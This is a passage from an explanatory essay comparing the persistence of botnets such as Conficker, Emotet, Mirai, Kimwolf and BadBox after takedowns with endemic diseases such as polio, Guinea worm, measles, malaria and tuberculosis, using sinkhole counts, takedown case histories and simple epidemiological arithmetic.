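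The 78% applies to Conficker's peak and doesn't explain its decline. Conficker often declined more slowly than Windows XP and Vista lost users as people replaced old computers, and the two rates were only weakly correlated (0.26). The researchers suggest that some of the remaining machines may be forgotten devices with built-in computers that nobody thinks to update.

### How long the decline takes

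At 0.009 a week, the number of infections halves every 77 weeks (ln 2 / 0.009), and a million infections must halve about 20 times to reach one. Nearly a million machines still had the worm in September 2014, so the different rates can be projected from there:

| Weekly rate of decline | Decline in a year | Time to halve | From a million to one | Left in late 2026, from a million in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
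| 0.005 (slow countries) | 23% | 139 weeks | 53 years | About 40,000 |
| 0.009 (median country) | 37% | 77 weeks | 29 years | About 3,000 |
| 0.0133 (fast countries) | 50% | 52 weeks | 20 years | About 200 |

The worldwide total should end up much closer to the first row than to the second. Suppose half of the million infections were in countries with the median rate and half in slow ones. In late 2026 the median countries would have about 1,600 left and the slow countries about 20,000. As the decline continues, slow countries make up a growing share of the total. The same presumably happens within each country, because careful owners clean their machines early, so even the slow rate may be too optimistic.

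### Three quantities that get called infections

Such a projection is hard to check because published figures for Conficker measure different things. People usually want the number of infected machines, which nobody can count directly.

Sinkholes count internet addresses, and Dark Reading's *Russia, U.S., and Ukraine are home to highest numbers of Conficker-infected IP* quotes a warning from Shadowserver that one address may not represent a single infection. Counts over long periods are far too high because machines change addresses. The sinkholes recorded 120 million different addresses in 2013 and 12 million in six weeks of late 2014, when around one million machines were infected. Counts can also be too low, because an office with hundreds of infected computers may use a single address, and sinkholes miss any machine whose firewall blocks its connections to them.

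Antivirus companies count detections on their own customers' computers. These may include computers that were never infected, because the software found the worm on a USB stick and blocked it before it could run. But long-standing infections are probably undercounted, since Conficker disables antivirus products and neglected machines often have no antivirus software. Microsoft's security products detected the worm on a steady 1.7 million computers from mid-2010 to mid-2011, according to *Conficker worm*, an encyclopedia-style article. Sinkhole figures from a little earlier were far higher. Shadowserver's December 2009 announcement, *Conficker may be forgotten, but it's not gone*, described a botnet of 6.5 million.

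A precise count may cover only some of the infected machines. In April 2009, the antivirus company Kaspersky identified 200,652 addresses in 24 hours, according to eWeek's *Conficker infection analysis turns spotlight on number of compromises*. Kaspersky counted only machines it saw exchanging updates directly with one another, and it estimated the total in the millions.

### Counts since 2014

DomainTools' *Conficker and a Brief Tutorial on Working With SIE Channel 80 Sinkhole* (2015) reports that more than 700,000 addresses were still regularly contacting the sinkholes in October 2015. Starting from a million in September 2014, the median rate of decline gives about 600,000 by that date and the slow rate about 760,000, so the projection held up reasonably well in its first year. But traffic had largely levelled off, which might have been an early sign that the decline was slowing.

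Later worldwide figures are less reliable. *Conficker worm* gives about 400,000 infections for mid-2015 and an estimated 500,000 for 2019. The systems the worm could infect were disappearing, so it is unlikely to have grown, and the two numbers probably come from different methods. Even the slow rate of decline would have left only about 290,000 infected machines in 2019, so if there really were 500,000, the worm declined more slowly than that.

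Shadowserver still supplies sinkhole data to network owners and national response teams. Its public *Dashboard* shows up to two years of figures by country, which is too short to test a decline this slow. Hong Kong's computer emergency response team (HKCERT), which uses Shadowserver's data, has published counts over a much longer period. *香港保安觀察報告2024年第三季* (2024), an HKCERT quarterly security report, lists 130 addresses with Conficker on the busiest day of the third quarter of 2024. The worm was then the seventh-largest botnet on the city's networks.

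Conficker was Hong Kong's largest botnet in the last quarter of 2013, when HKCERT counted 3,175 infected computers. In the first quarter of 2019, HKCERT reported 565 addresses. These figures imply an average decline of about 28% a year up to 2019 and 23% a year after that. Hong Kong's rate of decline was between the median and slow rates at first, and is now close to the slow one. If a million infections had fallen at Hong Kong's average rate since September 2014, about 26,000 would be left in late 2026.

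One city can't represent the world, and HKCERT's figures aren't perfectly consistent over time. It switched to its current data feeds in 2021 and warns against using the figures for direct comparisons. The 2024 figure had also fallen 23% in three months, as much as it normally falls in a year, so a single quarter may be misleading. But the recorded count fell from thousands to 130, and the error would have to be very large for the true count to have held steady or for the worm to have died out.

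All the sinkhole counts also miss networks without an internet connection, including those in many of the factories and plants where the worm still spreads. Tens of thousands is therefore a reasonable guess for the infections a sinkhole could detect in late 2026, but the total is higher.

### Old infections or new ones

The way Conficker persists seems to have changed over time. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was infecting 50,000 computers a day, including some it had infected before. At that rate it would have added about 18 million infections in a year. The total stayed at several million through the end of 2009, so most new infections must have been replacing ones that ended. Endemic diseases persist in the same way, and Conficker could do so only while there were enough vulnerable machines.

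From 2011 on, the number of infected machines fell steadily in almost every country, so each infection led, on average, to fewer than one new one. Few new vulnerable machines were appearing, because Windows 7 and later systems don't have the flaw Conficker exploited. Conficker therefore persists mostly because old infections remain, though reinfection may have slowed the decline considerably.

Version C gives a rough idea of how much new infections slowed the worm's decline. It could not infect new computers, and The Rendon Group reports that it fell from over a million addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. It therefore halved about every five months, while the versions that could spread held roughly level. The worm as a whole later declined more than three times as slowly, halving about every 18 months. If infections were still ending as fast as version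 C's had, each one must have been causing about 0.7 new ones.

The true figure is probably lower. Version C had shown people advertisements for fake antivirus software, which gave them a reason to clean their computers, and by 2011 many of the owners who would ever clean them had already done so. The sinkhole logs can't confirm or rule this out, because they don't record how old each infection is.

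## What happened to other botnets after they were taken down?

Conficker's makers abandoned it, so since 2009 defenders have faced a worm with no owner. Most botnets earn somebody money or serve a government, so their owners have reason to come back. How they return depends on what the takedown left behind, which may be the operators themselves, published source code, machines that are still infected, or a market that keeps supplying newly infected ones.

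### Emotet and its operators

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Later, its operators infected computers, mostly through email attachments, and other criminals used that access to install their own malware. According to SecurityWeek, this included TrickBot, itself a botnet, and Ryuk, which encrypts victims' files for ransom. In January 2021, police forces from several countries took over Emotet's servers. They found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that had apparently been infected since April 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Three months later, the German police used an uninstaller to remove Emotet from the machines they could reach.

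Ukrainian police arrested two people, but other members of the group stayed free. In November 2021 computers infected with TrickBot, which Emotet had spread for years, began downloading a new version of Emotet. By March 2022 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, had counted about 130,000 newly infected computers in 179 countries.

Emotet's return was a reseeding, because the new botnet did not grow from the old infections. Even a perfect cleanup in April would not have prevented it, since the operators still had their code and a partner with access to victims. The takedown still kept Emotet away for ten months, and as far as the two counts can be compared, it came back at less than a tenth of its former size. It went quiet in 2023.

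### Mirai and its descendants

In 2016 three Americans built Mirai, a worm that logs in to cameras, routers and video recorders with factory-set usernames and passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) puts its peak at about 600,000 devices. The makers used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. In September 2016 one of them posted the source code on a hacking forum. All three pleaded guilty in 2017, but by then other people were running their own versions.

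Seizing a botnet's servers doesn't remove the copies of its code that have already been published. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August 2026 on another botnet built from Mirai's code. Cloudflare (2026), a company that shields websites from attacks, classed 46.5% of the network-level attack traffic it blocked between July and September as Mirai. That figure covers a family of programs run by rival groups, not one botnet that has survived for ten years. Individual Mirai botnets often disappear, sometimes because a rival takes over their devices, but anyone can start another with code that already works.

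The best-known descendant is Aisuru, which researchers at the Chinese security company XLab first described in late 2024. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco) estimates that Aisuru had between one and four million infected machines in autumn 2025. The largest attack of 2025 reached 31.4 terabits per second, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*. It is hard to tell which botnet set the records of that period, because observers at first attributed some activity by a second botnet, Kimwolf, to Aisuru. The journalist Brian Krebs reports on his news site, Krebs on Security (2026), that someone used Aisuru to start Kimwolf in October 2025.

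Kimwolf spread through residential proxy services, which rent out people's home internet connections so that customers can hide where their traffic comes from. The proxy software often comes bundled with free apps or cheap TV boxes, and the household may not know it is there. Proxy services are supposed to stop customers from reaching other devices in the home, but Kimwolf's operators bypassed this restriction by using domain names that pointed to addresses inside the home network. They then looked for Android devices whose manufacturers had left on a testing tool that gave full control without a password. The home router's firewall did not stop the attack because it came through a device already behind the firewall.

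Benjamin Brundage, a student who founded the security company Synthient, worked out this method. He told Krebs on Security (2026) that after one takedown of its control servers, Kimwolf used it to grow from almost nothing to two million infected devices in a couple of days. Losing their old machines mattered little to the operators, because they could infect the same kinds of devices again faster than anyone could clean them.

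The developers also added features in response to the December takedowns. On 3 February 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a version that looked up its control servers through a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, where no registrar can cancel a name. It also had a backup server on the anonymity network Tor.

In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) lists domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure among the targets of the seizure warrants, but not the infected devices. Krebs on Security reported that Canadian police arrested Kimwolf's alleged operator in Ottawa in May.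 By then, the version of Kimwolf with the blockchain lookup had been running since before the seizures, as Bada (2026) points out in *Boîtiers Android TV*.

It is hard to tell how much the March operation achieved. Cloudflare counted 251 attacks above one terabit per second in the third quarter, down from 805 in the second, and thinks the takedowns may be the reason. But its report on the first half of the year implies only about 130 such attacks in the first quarter, most of them before the takedowns. The count therefore rose sixfold in the quarter after the operation, and in the third quarter it was still nearly twice its first-quarter level. Some of the increase may not have involved these botnets, since Cloudflare (2026) also saw a shift towards attacks that trick other people's servers into sending the traffic.

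Aisuru was still attracting attention in the summer. *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic* (Tarre, 2026) describes a July report in which the network operator Arelion linked the botnet to more than 500,000 devices, although the traffic data presumably include months before the seizures.

A less dramatic measure seems to have hurt Kimwolf more. After Brundage's warning, dozens of proxy providers closed the gap that let customers into home networks. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) credits this with helping to break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces. The providers didn't clean any infected TV boxes, but they made it harder to infect new ones, which lowers R for millions of devices at once.

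### Infections that outlived a takedown

From 2011, criminals used the Andromeda malware kit to install other programs, and some versions spread on USB sticks. In November 2017 the FBI, Europol and German police redirected about 1,500 of its domains to sinkholes. Within 48 hours, infected machines had contacted the sinkholes from around two million addresses in 223 countries. As with Conficker, most of those machines stayed infected.

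Infected machines keep contacting the same domains, which someone else can register if the owner stops paying for them. In January 2022, more than four years after the Andromeda takedown, Turla, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's security service, registered at least three of the botnet's expired domains. The security company Mandiant found that someone at a Ukrainian organisation had plugged in an infected USB stick a month earlier. Turla studied the machines that contacted its domains, and by September it had sent spying software to a selected target, without needing to break in because Andromeda had already infected the machine.

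Sality, a botnet of Windows computers that dates from 2003, lasted even longer. It attaches itself to program files and spreads with them over shared folders and removable drives. Its infected machines also pass instructions directly to one another, so there was no central server to seize. *Peer Pressure* (2026), an account by CrowdStrike, which helped disrupt the botnet in August 2026, explains that the infections renewed themselves without effort from the operator. Sality cost so little to run that a modest income from it was apparently enough for one person. CrowdStrike estimates that the operator's main program of the past eight years stole cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000.

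Defenders exploited the same design. Each infected machine keeps a list of others that it can contact and checks every 40 minutes whether they respond. It accepts any machine that answers correctly, without checking who runs it. CrowdStrike and its partners used this to replace the real entries in the lists with sinkholes, so the operator lost contact with the infected machines.

About 15,000 machines were in the botnet by then. Europol puts its peak at up to a million, according to CircleID, so Sality had already lost more than 98% of its machines before the takedown. Old Windows computers going out of use may explain much of that decline. The operation left the malware in place and does not prevent an infected program file on a USB stick from infecting another computer. Shadowserver is now working with internet providers and national response teams to notify victims, according to the U.S.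 Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

### Devices that arrive infected

BadBox 2.0 runs on cheap TV boxes, tablets and projectors that use a free version of Android without Google's security protections. Many are sold with the malware already on them, and others get it from an app that the buyer installs during setup.

In December 2024 Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, cut about 30,000 devices in the country off from the operators of the original BadBox botnet. German law lets the agency order large internet providers to redirect traffic from infected devices to a sinkhole. The operators adapted, and by March 2025 their new botnet had more than a million devices, according to heise online's *Badbox 2.0*.

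A group of companies then sinkholed several of the new domains. HUMAN Security's *Satori Perspectives* (2025) reports that nearly 500,000 devices, almost half the estimated total, were soon contacting the sinkholes instead of the operators. Four months later, Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) put the total at over 10 million. Much of the increase may be due to better counting. If the botnet was already that large in March, the sinkholes had reached only about 5% of it.

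Owners can do little about malware in a device's built-in software, because a factory reset restores it along with everything else. SecurityWeek notes that nobody could completely disrupt the BadBox botnet while devices were being infected in the supply chain. A presentation at SANOG, a conference of South Asian network operators, reported that in mid-2026 BadBox was present at every internet provider in Bhutan, affecting at least 2% of each one's network, and that little had been done about it.

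These devices are also valuable to other criminals. In January 2026, Kimwolf's operators shared a screenshot suggesting that they had broken into BadBox 2.0's control panel, Krebs on Security reported. Anyone with that access could presumably install new malware on millions of devices without finding a flaw in them.

In November 2026 Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes, and this time they could act against the source. Google concluded that a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had put the malware on the boxes itself and sold access to criminals. Devices must pass security tests to get Google's approval, but Videostrong's boxes loaded the malware just after the buyer first switched them on. Google cut ties with the company, fixed the weakness that made this possible and took legal action against the domains and servers.

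That should stop one manufacturer's supply, at least of approved devices. But Krebs on Security reports that the criminals who bought access from Videostrong have other ways to distribute their programs. The same month, researchers described another TV-box botnet with over 100,000 active devices a day, according to The Hacker News' *GreedyRat Botnet Turns Hijacked Android TV Boxes Into Cash* (2026). Like XCPE, it makes money by selling the household's bandwidth, which an owner has little reason to notice.

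### Cleaning machines that belong to someone else

If owners won't or can't clean their devices, defenders can sometimes do it remotely, provided they can send the malware a command it will execute. Sality, like Conficker, accepts commands only from its makers, so a sinkhole can't make it delete itself. Remote cleaning is possible when malware checks the source of its commands less strictly, or when police gain control of the servers it accepts commands from.

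Germany's federal police, the BKA, replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as an ordinary update. The file redirected each computer to servers under police control, then removed Emotet three months later, on 25 April 2021. It used the computer's own clock to determine the date, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. International Business Times' *Dangerous Malware Disrupted From Operation Months After Uninstalling Delay* reports that the delay gave investigators time to secure evidence and owners time to look for other malware.

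SecurityWeek reported that roughly one million computers received the update. There seems to be no public count of how many remained infected afterwards. A computer that was offline throughout would have missed the update. The uninstaller also removed only Emotet, so any TrickBot infection that had come with it remained.

The operation was legally awkward because the BKA was acting in a German criminal investigation, but its file ran on computers all over the world whose owners had not agreed to it. An FBI affidavit, quoted by Makologics, says that foreign agents had replaced the malware on servers "physically located in their jurisdiction". *Emotet Malware Taken Down By Global Law Enforcement Effort* (Ikeda, 2021) called the approach potentially problematic. An American warrant would not have solved the problem, since only about 45,000 of the 1.6 million infected computers (3%) were in the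 United States.

**PlugX.** The French security company Sekoia faced the border problem more directly with PlugX, spying software that Chinese hackers have used for many years. Around 2020, one group made it able to spread by USB stick. It spread far beyond its intended targets, and the group eventually abandoned the server that controlled it. In September 2023, Sekoia acquired the server's IP address for $7. Between 90,000 and 100,000 IP addresses contacted the server every day, and about 2.5 million contacted it over six months.

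This version of PlugX would delete itself on command and didn't check who sent the command. Sekoia could have sent it to every infected machine but had no legal right to alter other people's computers, so it offered to let each country's authorities decide for their own networks. Thirty-four countries asked for data on their infections and 22 showed interest in disinfection, but only ten went through with it. France began in July 2024, under the Paris prosecutor's office. By the end of the campaign, Sekoia's system had sent the command 59,475 times to 5,539 addresses. Some addresses may have received it more than once because several computers shared them or because computers were reinfected.

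The FBI obtained nine search warrants in Pennsylvania and had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks by the time the last warrant expired in January 2025. Since 2016, a federal rule has allowed one judge to authorise remote searches of hacked computers in many districts at once. Before that, investigators might have needed a warrant in each district.

Even if none of these addresses overlap with those in the other countries, the two efforts reached fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the number that connected on an ordinary day. Many of the rest were in countries that took no action. The delete command also misses offline computers and leaves the worm on USB sticks, so an owner's stick can reinfect a cleaned computer. Sekoia had also worked out how to clean the sticks, but changing files on people's storage devices is more intrusive and more likely to cause damage.

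**The KV botnet.** In December 2023, the FBI used the same kind of warrant against the KV botnet, which consisted mostly of old Cisco and Netgear routers. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China, used the botnet to hide its access to American infrastructure. The FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of routers in the United States and blocked their contact with the botnet.

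The block lasted only until the owner restarted the router, which was then as vulnerable as before. Most of these models were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. The only lasting remedy was to replace the routers, which a court-authorized command can't do.

The operators noticed at once, and over three days in early December they tried to reinfect about 2,100 Netgear routers, roughly a third of all such routers visible on the internet, according to Black Lotus Labs. Lumen blocked traffic to the control servers, and the attempt seems to have failed. In November 2024, though, the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding the botnet from the same kinds of outdated routers. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) describes American action against two more Chinese systems in September 2026. Uren expects Beijing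 to keep building them because they are so useful.

Mozi's kill switch was the most thorough of these efforts and the least accountable. Whoever sent it in 2023 had the makers' private key, so the infected devices accepted it as genuine. It replaced the malware, turned off some remote-access services and closed several network ports. Nobody has taken responsibility for it, so it has no known legal basis.

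The number of active devices fell from about 13,300 to 3,500 in three days that August, but Mohammed and colleagues found a daily average of about 12,500 for 2025, mostly recent infections. The earlier and later counts used different methods, so the botnet may not have fully recovered.

### Outbreaks that ended

A review of famous botnets makes persistence look more common than it is, because researchers rarely revisit malware that has disappeared. Several large outbreaks did end, some because their makers had programmed them to stop. Sobig.F, one of the fastest-spreading email worms of its time, appeared in August 2003 with instructions to stop spreading on 10 September, and it largely did. Code Red II, which attacked web servers, stopped spreading on 1 October 2001. Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had a stop date of 24 June 2012.

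An expiry date works only if the infected computers have the correct date. The original Code Red, which infected some 359,000 machines in a day in July 2001, was supposed to spread until the 19th of the month, attack a White House website and then go dormant. Some infected machines had the wrong date, so they were still spreading the worm when August began, and it began spreading rapidly again.

Other worms destroyed their hosts. Witty infected about 12,000 computers in under an hour in March 2004 and then began overwriting random parts of their hard disks. The damage was hard to miss, and a computer that no longer starts can't infect others. Witty had also reached almost every computer it could infect, so it had few new hosts. Within days it had nearly disappeared.

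Welchia's expiry date was a safety measure. Its unknown author released it in August 2003 to delete another worm, Blaster, and install the Microsoft update that kept Blaster out. Welchia was meant to remove itself in 2004. Unlike the police operations, it both cleaned computers and patched the vulnerability, but its scanning overloaded networks, and it changed computers without their owners' permission. Later disinfection campaigns have instead sent commands only to machines that are already infected.

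Few criminals now have a reason to program their malware to expire. Sobig.F and Code Red II date from a time when worms often made little or no money, but a botnet that rents out home internet connections earns more the longer its infections last.

### A steady supply of vulnerable devices

Botnets of household devices resemble endemic disease more closely than Conficker does, mainly because they have a steady supply of new hosts. Microsoft could cut off Conficker's supply by itself, but no single company can do that for cameras, routers and TV boxes, which come from hundreds of brands and may never get an update. People keep buying vulnerable devices, just as births keep adding children who have never had measles. If three million vulnerable devices were in use and each lasted five years, sales of 600,000 a year would keep the number constant.

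These devices also don't become immune. The original Mirai exists only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removes it. But the factory password remains, so the device may be infected again within minutes. As in the SIS model, a one-off cleanup therefore has no lasting effect.

BadBox 2.0 is superficially similar, but it persists through continual reseeding. The botnet can survive without its infected TV boxes spreading the malware, because new boxes leave the factory already infected. If the infected shipments stopped, the botnet would shrink as people replaced their boxes, whereas Mozi or a Mirai variant could carry on for as long as shops sold devices with weak passwords or unpatched flaws.

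Governments have begun to set security rules for new devices. Since April 2024, British law has banned manufacturers from giving all devices of a model the same easily guessed default password, and from December 2027 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require security updates for most connected products. Like vaccinating newborns, these rules protect only new hosts. If devices last five years, replacing the vulnerable ones already in people's homes would take about five years, and longer if unregulated sellers keep shipping more.

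## Why do most controlled diseases stay endemic?

Births keep supplying human diseases with new hosts, but most diseases that have outlasted a control campaign also survive in some other way, such as in an animal host or through infections that nobody notices. Vaccines, drugs and clean water have greatly reduced many of them, yet smallpox is still the only human disease people have eradicated.

### Polio and silent infection

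In 1988 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) set out to eradicate polio, which was paralysing about 350,000 people a year, mostly young children. In 2025 wild poliovirus caused 52 confirmed cases, 31 in Pakistan and 21 in Afghanistan, according to *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan* (Herriman, 2026). The wild virus is still endemic in only those two countries.

Only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Most infected people feel well or have a mild fever, but they can pass the virus on for weeks. The 52 cases therefore imply at least 10,000 infections. If each infection has a 1 in 200 chance of paralysing someone, the chance that n infections paralyse nobody is:

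(1 − 1/200)ⁿ

That comes to 61% for 100 infections and 8% for 500, so the virus can circulate in a small community for months before anyone has a reason to look for it. In north-eastern Nigeria, doctors found wild polio in 2016, two years after the country's last known case, and genetic comparison showed that the virus had been spreading undetected for about five years. The armed group Boko Haram controlled much of the area, and health workers couldn't get in. Programmes now also test sewage, which can reveal the virus before it paralyses anyone.

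Pakistan had an estimated 20,000 polio cases in the early 1990s and six in 2026 up to early October, according to *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (Herriman, 2026). Vaccinators reached more than 45 million children several times in those months, but the virus kept spreading around Peshawar and in the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border. In July, when the count was three, WHO saw a historic chance to eliminate the disease there, according to *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan* (Ahmed, 2026). But a low count is weak evidence that elimination is near, since Pakistan had one case in 2021 and 74 in 2024.

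Afghanistan had 42 polio cases by late October 2026, twice its total for 2025. Health authorities there blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). That may be part of the reason, but Pakistan had very few cases, and the Taliban government has restricted house-to-house vaccination, which leaves more children unprotected.

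The oral polio vaccine has also caused outbreaks. It contains live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children shed. This usually helps, because it immunises some of the people around them. But where many children have no immunity, the weakened virus can keep spreading for a year or more and regain the ability to paralyse. These vaccine-derived strains paralysed more people than the wild virus did in every year from 2017 to 2024.

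Most vaccine-derived polioviruses descend from type 2, one of the oral vaccine's three components. Wild type 2 had last appeared in 1999, so in April 2016 about 155 countries and territories switched to an oral vaccine without it. The planners expected vaccine-derived type 2 to die out once countries stopped using the vaccine that produced it. However, some strains were already circulating, and children born after the switch had little protection against them. Health workers fought the outbreaks with the old type 2 vaccine, which sometimes started new ones. In 2020 type 2 strains paralysed more than 1,000 people.

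A version of the vaccine that is much less likely to revert has been available since 2021, but outbreaks continue. In August 2026, *Quick takes* from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, covered polio in Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Neither country has endemic wild virus, so the strains were probably vaccine-derived.

### Guinea worm and its animal hosts

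People catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains its larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long comes out through a burning blister, usually on the leg or foot. Many people cool the blister in a pond, where the worm releases new larvae. There is no vaccine or medicine, so the campaign has relied on filtering water, treating ponds, and persuading people with an emerging worm to stay out of the water.

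The campaign against Guinea worm cut cases from about 3.5 million a year in 1986, when the Carter Center took over its leadership, to 10 in 2025, according to the Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). CIDRAP's *WHO highlights major progress* also gives 10 for 2025.

The campaign had assumed that only people kept the worm going. In 2012 health workers in Chad began finding the same species in dogs, which probably pick it up by eating raw fish, fish waste or frogs. Animal infections now far outnumber human ones, as the Carter Center's provisional figures for 2025 show:

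| Country | Human cases | Infected animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 0 | 445 |
| Chad | 4 | 147 |
| Angola | 0 | 70 |
| Mali | 0 | 17 |
| South Sudan | 2 | 3 |
| Ethiopia | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 683 |

Cameroon had no human cases for the second year running, yet it had nearly two-thirds of the infected animals. The human count measures how well people are protected but is a poor measure of how close the worm is to extinction. The number of infected animals worldwide rose slightly in 2025, although Chad cut its number by 47%.

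Dogs don't filter their water, so their owners have to tie them up and bury fish waste to keep Guinea worm from spreading. Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026) describes how hard this is to keep up in the Chadian province of Moyen-Chari. Animal infections there fell from 873 in 2019 to 26 in 2025, then rose to 32 by November 2026. Officials were concerned that owners were confining too few infected animals. The eradication campaign's first target date was 1995, and its current one is 2030.

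### Measles and unvaccinated children

Measles is so contagious that even a small gap in vaccination is enough for it to spread. WHO estimates that it infected about 11 million people in 2024 and killed 95,000. In other respects it should be an easier target than polio or Guinea worm, because nearly everyone who catches it gets a visible rash, it has no animal reservoir, and two doses of a cheap vaccine protect about 97% of recipients, usually for life.

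In 2016, the Americas became the first WHO region to eliminate measles. The region lost that status because of outbreaks in Venezuela and Brazil, regained it in 2024, and lost it again in November 2025 because of Canada. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia lost their national status a year later. In each country, the same lineage of the virus had circulated continuously for at least 12 months.

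That rule distinguishes reseeding from endemic persistence. A country can have dozens of imported outbreaks a year and keep its elimination status, as long as each one dies out. The United States had kept its status since 2000. Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) reports that the country had more than 5,400 measles cases and 10 deaths in 2026 by mid-November. PBS News' *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status* (2026) reports that the virus was spreading at the highest rate in more than 30 years, mostly among unvaccinated people.

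Contagion Live gives the share of American kindergartners with the measles vaccine as 92.4%. The Pan American Health Organization asks for at least 95% in every community. The difference looks trivial, but the formula R = R0 × (1 − p) shows why it isn't. With an R0 of 12, at the low end of the usual estimates, and a vaccine that protects 97% of recipients:

at 95% coverage: R = 12 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.97) ≈ 0.94

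at 92.4% coverage: R = 12 × (1 − 0.924 × 0.97) ≈ 1.24

Outbreaks shrink in the first case and grow in the second. With an R0 of 15, R would be above 1 even at 95%.

The calculation assumes that the whole population is vaccinated at the national kindergarten rate and mixes evenly, so it misses local pockets of low vaccination. Most American communities are well above the threshold, but a few are far below it. In Gaines County, Texas, more than one kindergartner in six had an exemption from vaccination when measles arrived in early 2025, and the outbreak that began there reached 762 cases.

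A country that loses its measles-elimination status can regain it. Canada has stopped the outbreak that led to its loss of status, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026). But about 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, and if 7.6% of them go unvaccinated, that adds more than 270,000 susceptible children a year.

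### Malaria, mosquitoes and money

The malaria parasite must develop inside a mosquito for at least ten days before the mosquito can infect anyone, and most mosquitoes die before then. If 90% survive each day, 35% are alive after ten days (0.9¹⁰). If an insecticide lowers daily survival to 70%, only 3% are. Shortening mosquitoes' lives can therefore cut transmission by more than 90%, while halving their number only halves it.

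The insecticide DDT made this practical in the 1940s. Earlier insecticides had to be sprayed on walls every week, but DDT kept killing mosquitoes for six months or more. In 1955 WHO launched a worldwide malaria eradication programme based on spraying houses. Mosquitoes in Greece had already become resistant to DDT in 1951, and supporters of eradication took this as a reason to hurry, before the world lost its best tool against malaria. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) covers the programme's history.

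The planners of the malaria campaign believed they already knew everything they needed to. They dropped older methods such as draining marshes, thought antimalarial drugs unnecessary at first, and discouraged local changes to the plan. Critics pointed out in 1955 that nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa. Later, mosquitoes in southern Mexico turned out to be avoiding sprayed surfaces, and in 1960 researchers confirmed that some parasites were resistant to chloroquine, the main drug. The United States, which had provided more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, stopped paying in 1963.

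Sri Lanka had been a model for the malaria eradication programme, with only 17 recorded cases in 1963. Its surveillance system failed to respond to four years of worsening figures, and in 1968 and 1969 the country had an epidemic of about half a million cases a year. WHO's member states conceded in 1969 that many countries could not eradicate malaria soon and should control it instead. The programme did rid many regions of malaria permanently, but most of those regions already had good control programmes.

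Malaria caused 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, about 95% of them in WHO's African region, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). Some old problems have returned in new forms. WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026* (2026) reports resistance to pyrethroids, the main insecticides on bed nets, in 48 of the 53 countries that provided data, and partial resistance to the leading drug, artemisinin, in four African countries. Some parasites have lost the gene for the protein that common rapid tests detect, so infected people can test negative.

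Malaria funding was $3.9 billion in 2024, against a target of $9.3 billion for 2025. It was about $4.3 billion in 2016, according to *There are no shortcuts to the top of a palm tree* by MSH, a health organisation that works on malaria. Cases have risen in southern Africa over the past two years, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). Even so, the number of countries with endemic malaria fell from 108 in 2000 to 80 in 2024, so more countries are eliminating the disease even as total cases grow worldwide.

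### Tuberculosis and latent infection

Tuberculosis bacteria can stay alive in the body for decades without making a person ill or infectious. Danish researchers documented one case in which the disease appeared 33 years after infection, by matching the patient's bacteria to a stored sample. Perhaps 5–10% of infected people ever become ill, most of them within two years.

By the usual estimate, about a quarter of the world's population, or two billion people, has been infected with tuberculosis. The number who still carry live bacteria may be much lower, because the tests detect an immune response that can outlast the infection. No test reliably identifies who will become ill, so health workers have to treat many people who would never have become ill.

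In the United States, where little transmission remains, most cases come from this reservoir. The CDC estimates that up to 13 million people there have a latent infection and that reactivation of old infections causes more than 80% of the roughly 10,000 cases a year. That is about one reactivation a year for every 1,600 people with a latent infection. At the same rate, the two billion people with latent infections worldwide would produce more than a million cases a year, even if all transmission stopped. The true figure could be well above or below this, but the disease would still take decades to disappear.

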